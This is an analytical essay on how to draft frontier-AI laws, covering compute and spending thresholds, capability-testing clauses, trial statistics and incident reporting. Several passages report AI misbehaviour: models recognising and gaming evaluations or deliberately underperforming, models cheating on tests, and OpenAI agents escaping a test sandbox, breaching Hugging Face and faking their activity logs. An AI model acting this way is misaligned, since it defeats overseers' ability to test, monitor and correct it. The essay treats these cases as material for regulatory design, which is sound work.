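In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for starting with the company. They would apply special duties to the large businesses at the frontier of AI development, identified by something like their total spending on AI research and development.

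Part of their case is that many of the dangers come from a lab's conduct as an organisation. Poor security can let someone steal model weights or the research methods behind several models, and a lab can use a model carelessly before releasing it. A rule that starts with one finished model is poorly suited to these risks. A threshold based on total spending is also harder to avoid than one based on the size of a single training run. It would cover a lab with ten models trained with 9×10^25 operations each, but not a small start-up that happened to cross a compute threshold.

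A test based only on spending would miss a small company that builds a dangerous model. Capable models get cheaper to make over time, and a company that copies a rival's abilities may need only a fraction of the rival's budget. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach works best if the most serious dangers appear first at the companies that spend the most. That has been a reasonable assumption so far, but it gets weaker the longer a given capability has existed.

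A spending threshold can also cover the wrong businesses. A carmaker, for example, might spend billions on self-driving software and never train a general-purpose model. The July FRONTIER Act avoids this by making 10^26 operations the entry condition and using spending only to determine a company's tier. It therefore keeps the main weakness of compute thresholds, because a company that spends $20 billion but keeps every model below 10^26 operations has no duties under the bill. Drafters could close this gap by covering any company that either trains a model above the compute threshold or spends more than a set amount on general-purpose models.

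### Small words that decide coverage

Any test based on company size needs a rule for corporate groups, or a business could put its lab in a subsidiary with no revenue. SB 53 counts affiliates, meaning anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it or shares a controller with it, "directly or indirectly, through one or more intermediaries". The July text of the FRONTIER bill in the U.S. House of Representatives defines an affiliate only by control "through an intermediary".

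Suppose a parent company with $200 billion in annual revenue directly owns a lab that earns $40 million a year and spends $12 billion on development over 36 months. In California the parent's revenue makes the lab large. Read literally, the July bill would not count the parent's revenue, because there is no intermediary between the two companies. The lab's own revenue of $120 million over 36 months would make it large but not very large, so it would not need an independent verification organisation. If the parent owned the lab through a holding company, the lab would become very large. This looks like a drafting mistake, since no policy explains the difference. A court might correct it, but adding "directly or" to the bill would be safer. Neither text defines "control", so an investor with a big minority stake could also argue that its revenue doesn't count.

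SB 53 requires a new transparency report when a large lab substantially modifies a model, but it lets each lab decide what counts as a substantial modification. The July bill defines the term as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that makes a risk assessment necessary, and gives releasing the weights as an example. This definition handles open releases better, since a lab couldn't exclude them through its own definition, but it handles retraining worse. A lab could use more reinforcement learning to make a model much better at cyberattacks, release it in the same product, and argue that it had not changed how it deployed the model. Regulators could reply that the model was new, but the bill doesn't define "new".

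The July bill uses the same term in counting compute, where SB 53 uses "material modifications". The term makes little sense there, because publishing weights or adding a product feature need not involve any training. A lab that trained an existing model on another large body of text could argue that this was not fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or a change in deployment, and leave the compute out of the total. The drafters need one term for changes to the model and another for changes to its release.

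Both definitions of "deploy" make an exception for outside testing that depends on the lab's "primary purpose", which leaves room for long trials. A lab might let 200 companies use an unreleased model in their businesses for six months, collect their comments and call the arrangement an evaluation. A limit on the number of testers or the length of the trial would make that harder. A lab that only uses its models internally does not deploy them, but training alone still makes it a frontier developer.

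Cross-references can cause trouble too. The July bill numbers its definitions from (1) to (22) but cites them by letter. It defines a frontier developer by the computing power "set forth in subsection (l)", but there is no subsection (l). The intended meaning is clear enough, because l is the twelfth letter of the alphabet, the twelfth definition is "frontier model", and the other letters match in the same way. A judge would probably read the references as the drafters meant them, but it's careless to make the bill's whole coverage depend on a subsection that a defendant can truthfully say doesn't exist.

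Trahan may already have fixed some of this in the revised bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the bill's full text was still unavailable on 29 November, so the wording of its definitions is unknown.

### Copies, open weights and foreign labs

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Suppose the model with 2×10^11 active parameters generates 2×10^13 tokens to train a student with 3×10^10. Training the student takes 3.6×10^24 operations, which is below both thresholds. Generating the data takes about 8×10^24 more, at two operations per weight per token. The AI Act's preamble counts synthetic data generation as part of training, which brings the total to 1.16×10^25, just over the European threshold. Under the US texts, the student stays well below 10^26 even if all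 of this counts, so another company that trained it wouldn't be a frontier developer.

Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that the RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in 2025, also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. A later amendment brought the act's coverage into line with California's. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* finds the two states' definitions identical, except that New York exempts academic research at universities and requires some link to the state. Neither difference concerns distillation. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might become dangerous, and left them for a future law.

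The US texts don't exempt open-weight developers, who publish their weights for anyone to download, but these developers' duties don't pass to the people who download the model. SB 53 applies to someone who has personally used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of computing power, so it probably doesn't cover a start-up that strips the safeguards from a downloaded model with a small amount of fine-tuning. That protects thousands of harmless users, but it leaves nobody with a duty for the altered version. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes its provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute, but removing safeguards usually takes far less.

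All of these laws can cover foreign labs. New York requires that someone develop, deploy or operate the model at least partly in the state, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the same condition in Illinois. Gluck notes that SB 53 has no explicit condition of this kind. But a state would struggle to collect a penalty from a company with no staff or assets in the country. An American cloud business that hosts a foreign open-weight model and sells access to it has no duties under these laws, because it didn't train the model. A legislature could place some duties on the first company to offer such a model commercially, much as product-safety law often holds importers responsible for foreign goods.

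### Keeping the thresholds current

A fixed compute threshold goes out of date. There is reason to raise it as chips get cheaper and ordinary companies can afford 10^26 operations, but also to lower it as training methods improve and labs need fewer operations to reach the same capability. Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that continued for two years, a capability that once took 10^26 operations would take 1.25×10^25.

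The July FRONTIER Act would let the new Under Secretary respond to only one of these trends. The bill instructs the official to set each threshold so that it covers the models and developers that pose catastrophic risk, taking account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". But it gives the official power only to "increase" the thresholds. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also notes this limit. An official who found that cheaper models had become dangerous could publish that conclusion at the two-yearly review but couldn't lower the thresholds to cover them. Replacing "increase" with "adjust" would fix this, though Congress might want to set a minimum so that an agency couldn't extend the law to small companies on its own.

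Only California's legislature can change the thresholds in SB 53, and the law directs the Department of Technology to prefer definitions that let a company know early whether it will be covered, that are simple to apply, and that outsiders can check. Compute and revenue meet the first two criteria well but are harder to check, because outsiders usually have to estimate a lab's training compute and a private company need not publish its accounts. A test based on what a model can do would track danger more closely, but it fits the department's instructions less well because a lab couldn't know the result before training.

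## Writing duties to test models

A compute threshold determines whether a law covers a lab, but it doesn't show whether the lab's model can break into a power company's network. To find that out, someone has to test the model on that task or a similar one, which developers call a capability evaluation. The simplest evaluations are lists of questions. More demanding ones give the model hacking tools and a practice network to attack, or compare how well novices do a laboratory task with and without the model's help. If a law requires only that labs "test" their models, a lab can choose the easiest kind of evaluation.

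### What a testing clause has to settle

The clause first has to name the dangers. The EU's Code of Practice names four that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The American AI Security Act, a House bill of 10 November 2026, has a shorter list. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, government reviewers would look for serious cyber threats and help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A model that was good at evading its operators could pass that review without being tested for it. Any fixed list will also miss dangers nobody has thought of, so the Code also asks for "open-ended testing". Labs rarely promise to search for such dangers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025)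 gave most of the 12 companies it studied a score near zero on that point.

Testing a different version of a model can reverse the result. Labs train their public models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal can look like inability. Testers therefore need a version with as few safeguards as possible, which labs call "helpful-only", to measure capability, and the version customers will get to check whether the safeguards work. A lab that tests only the customer version learns little about what a thief could do with stolen weights. The clause also has to cover later training, because a lab could finish its tests in March, run six more weeks of reinforcement learning and release a much more capable model in May.

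When a model should be tested depends on the danger. Tests before internal use matter most for loss of control, since a model can do this harm without leaving the company. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wants mandatory risk assessments before a lab trains an advanced model or deploys it internally. An assessment before training would have to be a forecast from earlier or smaller models, because the new model doesn't exist yet. Once training starts, the lab can test saved copies of the model. Under the Code, labs should run "lighter-touch" evaluations at trigger points they set in advance, such as an amount of compute.

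Test results also go out of date after release, as users connect a model to new tools and put it to new uses. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that the EU's AI Act tacitly assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable once it is on the market, and that this assumption fits AI agents badly. They describe Anthropic's attempts to have its model Claude run a vending machine. The second attempt went much better than the first in the company's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. A drafter can require new tests every six months, or whenever the lab gives a model new tools, but no schedule will cover every setting in which customers use it.

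Testers can also put more or less effort into elicitation, which means drawing out what a model can do. Better prompts, extra tools and more time to work can greatly improve performance without retraining. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) estimated that most of the techniques it reviewed improved performance as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would. A lab that skips these techniques will underestimate what a determined attacker could get from its model.

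Another question is who should do the testing. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims still rest on tests by the companies themselves or by vendors they choose. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine auditing regimes, mostly in high-risk American industries such as aviation. They recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings ("white-box" or "grey-box"). Private firms could run tests that need only the model's answers ("black-box"). Their comparison shows how governments divide this work but doesn't measure which division works best.

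Independent testers can do little without access to the models. New York has launched a state testing programme with more than 80 scientists, but Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* notes that the programme can study only what companies disclose publicly. It can't test a model before release, when a bad result would be most useful.

A clause must also specify which test results require the lab to act, including whether it must act when the results are unclear. If the lab must act only once tests prove a model dangerous, it benefits from weak testing. Requiring it to act unless tests rule the danger out gives it a reason to test well, though it must then also act when the science isn't advanced enough to rule the danger out.

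The lab needs to keep a record that someone else could check: the exact version it tested, the tools and time it allowed, and every attempt, including those it abandoned. It should write down its plan beforehand, because otherwise it could run ten tests and report only the two that went well.

### Three ways to impose the duty

California's SB 53 leaves almost all of these choices to the lab, because it requires a large developer only to describe its testing and then follow that description. This gives labs a reason to write vaguely. If a lab promises to "assess cyber capability using appropriate methods before major releases", an inspector could hardly ever prove a breach. A lab that promises 500 attempts at 40 named tasks has a better plan but is far easier to prosecute.

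Before SB 53 took effect, Stelling and colleagues scored 12 AI companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% overall and 17% on analysing and evaluating risk. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development. These scores measure what companies wrote, not how well they test. Still, a law that turns such documents into binding duties starts with weak commitments. Legislators probably had to accept this to pass the law, since CSIS found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while those that became law mirrored industry practice.

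The EU sets a standard for how well developers must test their models. Article 55 of the AI Act requires model evaluation "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including conducting and documenting adversarial testing. Under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, signatories must conduct "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations" and use techniques that "minimise the risk of under-elicitation". They must at least "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" relevant to the risk, and must also match how customers will probably use the model, including its tools.

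The Code is unusually specific about resources. Evaluation teams must have adequate access to the model, which can include the version with the fewest safeguards, and adequate time, for example at least 20 business days. Signatories must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process or they looked early for evaluators and couldn't find any. Under these rules, the lab with "appropriate methods" would have to explain which attackers it had in mind and why its testers were as good as those attackers. An inspector would need considerable expertise to judge the explanation. Article 92 of the Act lets the Commission demand access to a model and evaluate it directly.

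The SAFE AI Act draft, as Hashim and colleagues described it, would go further and place government testers inside AI companies. This part of the bill could easily change. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office used the phrase "an outside set of eyes" when it announced the bill's outline in November but did not mention evaluators inside companies, and one sponsor said they were still seeking comments.

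*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) makes a similar proposal, citing as precedents the federal examiners who oversee large banks and nuclear plants from the inside and the Pentagon staff stationed in contractors' factories. Someone on site can choose a test that the lab hasn't prepared for and see what the lab leaves out of its own tests. Other federal proposals involve less contact. CNA's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* reports that in September senators were discussing letting the Commerce Secretary send in government auditors to test products. The U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy, and Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that participation would be mandatory above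 a compute threshold.

OpenAI's own evaluation programme shows why the definition of access matters. In September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", and in November the company announced that staff from four outside organisations would become "embedded assessors". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, who says that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research, one of the four, has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee whom the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that no standards for this kind of evaluation exist yet.

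A statute could list what evaluators may use: the helpful-only version of the model, the model's written reasoning, the lab's own test results, enough computing power, staff messages about safety, and interviews without a manager present. Labs would object that such a list exposes trade secrets, and government testers do need strict confidentiality rules. But "employee-like" access would be a poor substitute for the list, because an ordinary employee may not have access to half of these things.

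Government testers may not be impartial. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the Commerce Department's AI centre, an independent division, were asked to report informally to a White House office. An administration could use such a channel to help a favoured company's model pass. Testers who work inside a company may also grow too close to it. David Beim's 2009 report for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that the Bank's supervisors had been too deferential to the banks they oversaw. Rotating testers between labs would help, but some of the knowledge they build up would be lost.

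Deadlines can also cut government testing short. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a federal plan under which a lab could release its model if the government didn't finish testing in time. The American AI Security Act has a similar provision, with a deadline of 30 days, or 60 with an extension. A lab that supplied incomplete files could use up much of that time. The drafter can prevent this by starting the testing period only when the testers confirm that they have everything on the list.

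### Rewriting "shall test for dangerous cyber capability"

The table starts with the vague version and adds one element at a time. The numbers are illustrations.

| Words in the clause | What a lab could still do |
|---|---|
| "A developer shall test for dangerous cyber capability" | Ask the model ten quiz questions about hacking |
| "... by testing whether the model can, without human help, take over a practice company network" | Use the public version, which refuses to try |
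| "... using the final weights, in the version with the fewest safeguards" | Test after its staff have used the model for months |
| "... before anyone outside the evaluation team uses the model, and again after any further training" | Allow five minutes and no hacking tools |
| "... making 20 attempts on each of the 40 networks in Schedule A, with the tools in Schedule B and up to 48 hours for each attempt" | Decide that taking over ten networks is acceptable |
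| "The model has the capability if any attempt succeeds" | Discard a successful attempt as a technical fault |
| "The developer shall file its test plan 14 days before testing and keep full logs of every attempt, including abandoned ones, for five years" | Falsify the logs, or train the model to do badly on Schedule A |

An inspector could check compliance with the last version mostly from files, by confirming that the plan arrived 14 days before testing and that the 800 attempts left 800 logs. Counting one success as enough is reasonable because an attacker can also try many times and needs to succeed only once.

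Because the clause is this precise, it is a prescriptive rule and has the weaknesses of one. The networks in Schedule A will become too easy, so the schedules should be in regulations that an agency can amend quickly. The clause should also specify where the test happens. The Hugging Face breach began in one of OpenAI's own tests, and Random Lengths News refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their testing environments. A drafter could require an isolated network, which would make the test safer but less realistic, because agents in ordinary use often have internet access.

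### How many trials are enough

The same kind of precision is possible for safeguards. Suppose a tester sends a model dangerous requests and counts a failure each time it gives real help. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is

(1 − p)^n

The highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance equal to 5%:

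p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With 300 clean trials, p is 0.99%, so the result supports a claim that the failure rate is below about 1%, but nothing stronger. Supporting a rate below 0.1% takes 2,995 clean trials. With one failure in 300 trials, the result supports only a rate below about 1.6%. A lab that allows one failure needs 473 trials to support a rate below 1%.

The formula also shows a weakness in the cyber clause. If a model can take over a particular network in 5% of attempts, a test of 20 attempts has a 36% chance of missing this. It takes 59 attempts to bring that chance below 5%.

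Even a very low failure rate may offer little protection against someone who keeps trying. At a rate of 0.1%, a user who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attackers do better because they learn from each refusal and adjust the next request. The calculation also applies only to requests like those in the test, and attackers look for different ones. Once one person finds a method that works, thousands of others can copy it.

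Correlated prompts weaken the result further. A tester who needs 300 requests may write 30 and produce ten rewordings of each. If the model refuses one wording, it will probably refuse the other nine, so the rewordings add less information than new requests would. Statisticians estimate the effective number of trials as

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)r)

where m is the size of each group and r is the correlation within it. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 trials are worth about 55, and the supported failure rate rises from 1% to about 5%. If the rewordings always produced the same result, there would be only 30 real trials and the figure would be almost 10%.

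A good clause would therefore make the lab report the failure rate its test can rule out, after correcting for related prompts, instead of just the number of trials. It would also require new prompts after every fix, because a lab that repairs its filter and repeats the same 300 requests has shown only that it fixed those. For determined attackers, the clause needs a separate requirement, such as 500 hours of work by skilled testers whom the lab pays for each bypass they find. A regulator can't calculate a failure rate from 500 hours without success, so it has to judge whether the testers were skilled enough.

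### When the test stops measuring the danger

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency revealed that Volkswagen's diesel cars had passed emissions tests by using software that detected an official test from signs such as steering, speed and air pressure, and switched on the full emission controls only during the test. On the road the cars produced up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The agency's notice covered about 482,000 cars in the United States, and Volkswagen later put the worldwide number at about 11 million.

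A lab could copy this quite directly, with a filter that becomes stricter when a request comes from an evaluator's account. It could also get a similar result without meaning to cheat. If engineers train several versions of a model and choose the one with the best safety score, they tend to pick a version that suits that particular test.

Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the problem by putting portable instruments in the cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Evaluators can do the equivalent for AI by testing the public product through ordinary accounts and keeping some test questions secret from the lab. A statute can also forbid developers to train on an official test or to treat evaluators' requests differently from other users', except to give evaluators extra access. Questions that run on the lab's own computers can end up in its logs, so the most sensitive tests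 may need to run on government machines. Realistic tests can also lead to looser limits. When the EU introduced road tests for new car models in 2017, it initially let them emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides.

An AI model may recognise that it is being tested. Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the evaluation as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human group. Newer models are probably better at this. Recognising a test also affects how models behave. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signals of being in a test, the model misbehaved more often in some of the company's evaluations.

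The Code partly covers this by directing labs to minimise the risk that a model deceives its testers, for example by deliberately doing badly. A stricter clause could require tests built from real users' tasks, a count of how often the model indicated that it suspected a test, and a second round of tests with the model's internal signals of that suspicion suppressed. But a model can suspect a test without writing it down, and a lab that trained its model to stop mentioning its suspicions would report a low count. Suppressing the signals requires access to the model's internals, and nobody can yet be sure of having found every signal.

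Other tests become less useful as models improve. Cybench is a set of 40 hacking exercises from 2024. The best model tested then solved 17.5% of them without guidance, and by February 2026 Anthropic was reporting that Claude Opus 4.6 could solve nearly all of them. A test that every new model passes can't show which one is more dangerous. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act in the U.S. House of Representatives, private bodies would assess the largest labs. To address this problem, each body would need a plan for keeping its benchmarks up to date, and would lose its licence if technology made its methods obsolete. Under California's recommendations, licensed bodies would also turn state standards into testing procedures, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

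Revoking an assessor's licence for using an old test is drastic, and an agency may hesitate to do it when there are few other assessors. Under a simpler rule, a model that scores above 90% on a capability test would be presumed to have the dangerous capability until a harder test shows otherwise. The lab would then have a reason to pay for the harder test, but also a reason to make it too hard, so somebody else should approve it.

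"State of the art" avoids most of this updating, because the standard rises as methods improve. It works well in fields where experts broadly agree on the best methods, but in AI evaluation, two labs could use quite different methods to test for the same danger and each find respectable scientists to defend its choice. The Code's glossary sets the state of the art above accepted best practice, which prevents labs from citing each other's habits as a defence but also makes the standard harder to identify. Stelling and colleagues found that even a company matching the highest score any company had achieved on each criterion would total only 39% for risk analysis and evaluation.

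Drafters can add fixed minimums to the moving standard, such as the number of trials and the logs in the cyber clause, and have an agency publish a yearly list of methods it accepts. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* suggests something similar, a common scale of hazard levels with safeguards for each, which federal agencies would check against real incidents and publish within six months. A lab using another method would have to explain in writing why it was at least as good. This gives inspectors something definite to enforce, but the agency can list only methods that already exist, and for loss of control in particular there may not yet be one good enough to list.

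## Writing duties to report and publish

Test results stay inside a lab unless the lab chooses to share them or a law requires it to. The state statutes require four documents: a published framework, a transparency report at release, confidential summaries of risk from internal use, and incident reports. These documents go to different readers, and a drafter should ask what each reader could do with the information.

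### Four documents and their readers

Anyone can read the framework, so researchers can compare labs' commitments and the Attorney General can compare a large lab's conduct with its promises. But no official in California can make a lab rewrite a weak framework. Readers can see when a lab loosens a commitment, because SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a materially modified framework, with a justification, "within 30 days". A lab might exploit the delay by relaxing its rule on biological safeguards on 1 March, releasing a model under the new rule on 5 March and publishing the change on 31 March. The Attorney General might answer that the old version still applied on 5 March. A drafter can settle the point by adding "no modification takes effect until the developer has published it".

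The transparency report is for customers and outside researchers. Most of what every frontier developer must include could come from a product page: contact details, release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Researchers therefore get conclusions without the data needed to check them. *California's SB 53*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, notes that SB 53 does not include SB 1047's requirements to disclose testing.

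The report is due "before, or concurrently with" release, so outsiders may first learn of a worrying result when the model is already on sale. Changing those words to "at least 14 days before" would give them time to object, but competitors would also learn what is coming. The July FRONTIER Act has a sensible exception for models that a lab supplies under confidentiality for security reasons. The lab could postpone publication if it gave the Under Secretary the report by the time it supplied the model.

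In California, the summaries of risk from internal use go only to the Office of Emergency Services (OES), which must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. SB 53 lets officials pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but that clause does not mention the internal-use summaries. If a summary showed that an unreleased model was evading its lab's monitoring, OES would have no express power to send it to the federal government. New York's Department of Financial Services may share such summaries with other government bodies, according to Gluck. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, criticise limits on sharing because these summaries are among the most likely sources of information relevant to national security.

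SB 53 requires a summary of "any assessment" of internal-use risk, so a lab that assesses less has less to report. Arnold and Llerena warn that this kind of duty gives labs an incentive to skip assessments or do them badly unless the law sets minimum requirements. California lets a large developer choose its own reasonable schedule for sending the summaries, whereas in Illinois the schedule needs the agency's agreement, as Hunton explains.

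OES must review every incident report a lab sends, but SB 53 gives it no power to order the lab to do anything in response. If a lab's model attacks a company, the act doesn't require the lab to warn that company. A report to OES isn't a public disclosure either, as KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out.

### Whether an escaped model is an incident

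The test that led to the Hugging Face breach in July 2026 measured how well several OpenAI models could hack when they ran with fewer safeguards than customers get. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got out of their isolated test environment and also compromised parts of the company's own research systems. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. No human directed the models to do this.

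The table shows whether each event meets each of two definitions of a critical safety incident. New York and Illinois use California's definition, so the results under California's law would also hold under theirs once those laws are in force.

| Type of incident | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July text | The OpenAI incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, modification of or theft of model weights | Only if it "results in death or bodily injury" | Always | Outside SB 53, since nobody was hurt; inside the July text only if someone or something reached the weights |
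| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes | No: far below 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control of a model | Only if it causes "death or bodily injury" | Always | Outside SB 53; probably inside the July text |
| Deceiving the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring | Only outside a test designed to elicit this, and only if it shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Same | Arguable |

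The federal text on model weights and loss of control matches California's, except that it omits the phrases "that results in death or bodily injury" and "causing death or bodily injury". Under the federal text, a lab would therefore have to report stolen weights or a loss of control while there was still time to prevent injuries.

Under California's law, OpenAI's duty to report therefore depends on whether its agents used deception. In July, Arnold and Llerena considered this uncertain, partly because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Mission Local later reported that, according to the research nonprofit METR, the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which makes deception easier to argue. The law excludes deception only during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, so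 KQED's report that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation is too broad.

Increased catastrophic risk is harder to show. OpenAI could point to the limited damage, while the Attorney General could quote the company's description of the incident as a "warning shot". According to Mission Local, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". OpenAI published its full account 16 days later.

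The July FRONTIER Act is clearer on this point, but it doesn't define "loss of control". OpenAI wrote that its models were approaching capabilities that "could allow for real loss of control", which suggests it did not consider this incident a real loss of control. A less forthcoming lab could take the same view and not disclose a similar incident.

### What starts the clock

The incident clauses differ in their deadlines and in what a lab must know before the deadline starts to run.

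| Text | The clock starts when the lab | Deadline | If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | discovers the incident | 15 days | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | OES |
| New York RAISE Act | determines that an incident has occurred, or learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one has | 72 hours | 24 hours, to an authority | Department of Financial Services |
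| Illinois SB 315 | learns facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours | 24 hours | The state's emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | learns facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours | 24 hours, to a law enforcement agency | Under Secretary of Commerce |
| EU Code of Practice | becomes aware that its model was involved | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | No separate deadline | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

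California may soon shorten its deadline. The panel that Newsom convened recommended cutting it to 48 hours and widening the range of incidents that labs must report, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The panel's work followed a September order in which Newsom asked for ways to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", as CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported.

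Clarifying when the reporting period starts may help more than shortening it. SB 53 leaves "discovering" so open that Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* advises companies to define the term themselves. OpenAI's account includes four dates on which the reporting period might have started. The table is based on the assumption that the events qualified as an incident.

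| Possible start | 48 hours | 72 hours | 5 days | 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May (31 May at the latest): an internal team sees an agent communicating and using the internet without permission | 2 June | 3 June | 5 June | 15 June |
| 5 July: the company opens a security incident after an outage | 7 July | 8 July | 10 July | 20 July |
| 19 July: a security alert leads to an investigation | 21 July | 22 July | 24 July | 3 August |
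| 20 July: investigators connect the activity to Hugging Face | 22 July | 23 July | 25 July | 4 August |

The agents got into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. Any of the deadlines would have required a report before that date if counted from late May, but none would have if counted from 20 July. Moving the start from 20 July to 31 May brings the report forward by 50 days, while cutting the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours brings it forward by 13. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, so it would have met every deadline counted from 19 or 20 July.

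The people who handled the July outage did not know the significance of what the other team had seen in May. The statutes put the duty on the "frontier developer", which is a company, but they don't specify whose knowledge counts as the company's. A drafter could add that a developer knows a fact when any employee or contractor with research, security or safety duties knows it. Labs would then have good reason to make staff pass warnings on quickly.

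What staff know depends on how closely the lab monitors its models. OpenAI said it was not running its software for monitoring models' written reasoning on these tests. The company estimated that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. If a legal deadline for reporting starts only when a lab learns of an incident, the lab has some reason not to monitor. In August OpenAI asked California to require monitoring while labs train and evaluate models, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, objected that the cost could protect established labs from smaller competitors. Applying the duty only to large developers would meet most of that objection.

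A low knowledge standard also does little good if the definition of an incident requires a difficult judgement. In New York, a lab will need grounds to believe that an incident occurred. For deception, that includes grounds to believe that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk, which may be impossible to judge within 72 hours. A lab that fears publicity can reasonably conclude that it doesn't yet believe anything reportable has happened, and it may never revisit the question.

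A lab that fears penalties may report too much. METR has found that models routinely try to cheat on its hardest tests. If a lab runs a million test attempts a month and a model breaks some restriction in 0.1% of them, a cautious lawyer who reads "loss of control" broadly will send the state 1,000 reports a month. *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), includes how to triage incident information among the choices California faces in implementing SB 53. Triage is much harder if an important report arrives among hundreds of trivial ones.

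The trigger should therefore be something an engineer can observe. One possible wording is "A developer shall report any event in which a frontier model gains access to a computer system, account or network that the developer has not authorised it to use." If the system belongs to somebody else, the lab would send a short notice to the state and the owner within 72 hours. The lab would report events inside its own network in a monthly list. The unauthorised internet access in May would have appeared on a list in June, weeks before the break-in, although someone at the agency would still have had to notice it.

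Arnold and Llerena suggest that a lab file a simple notice first and a thorough report once it has dealt with the emergency. The EU Code already works roughly this way, with updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. SB 53 requires only a brief report, and a lab that learns more "may" file an amended one. Changing "may" to "shall" would require the lab to tell the state about earlier warnings it later discovered, such as those OpenAI had in May.

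European rules may not cover this case, despite the five-day deadline. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers harm to people, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property and the environment, but unlike the Code, it does not separately list cybersecurity breaches. The Act's duties also concern models on the EU market, and OpenAI never meant to release the main model in this case. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says OpenAI did not report a separate incident in May involving RubyGems, a library of shared software, and suggests that uncertainty about the duty's scope may be part of the reason.

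### What California has received

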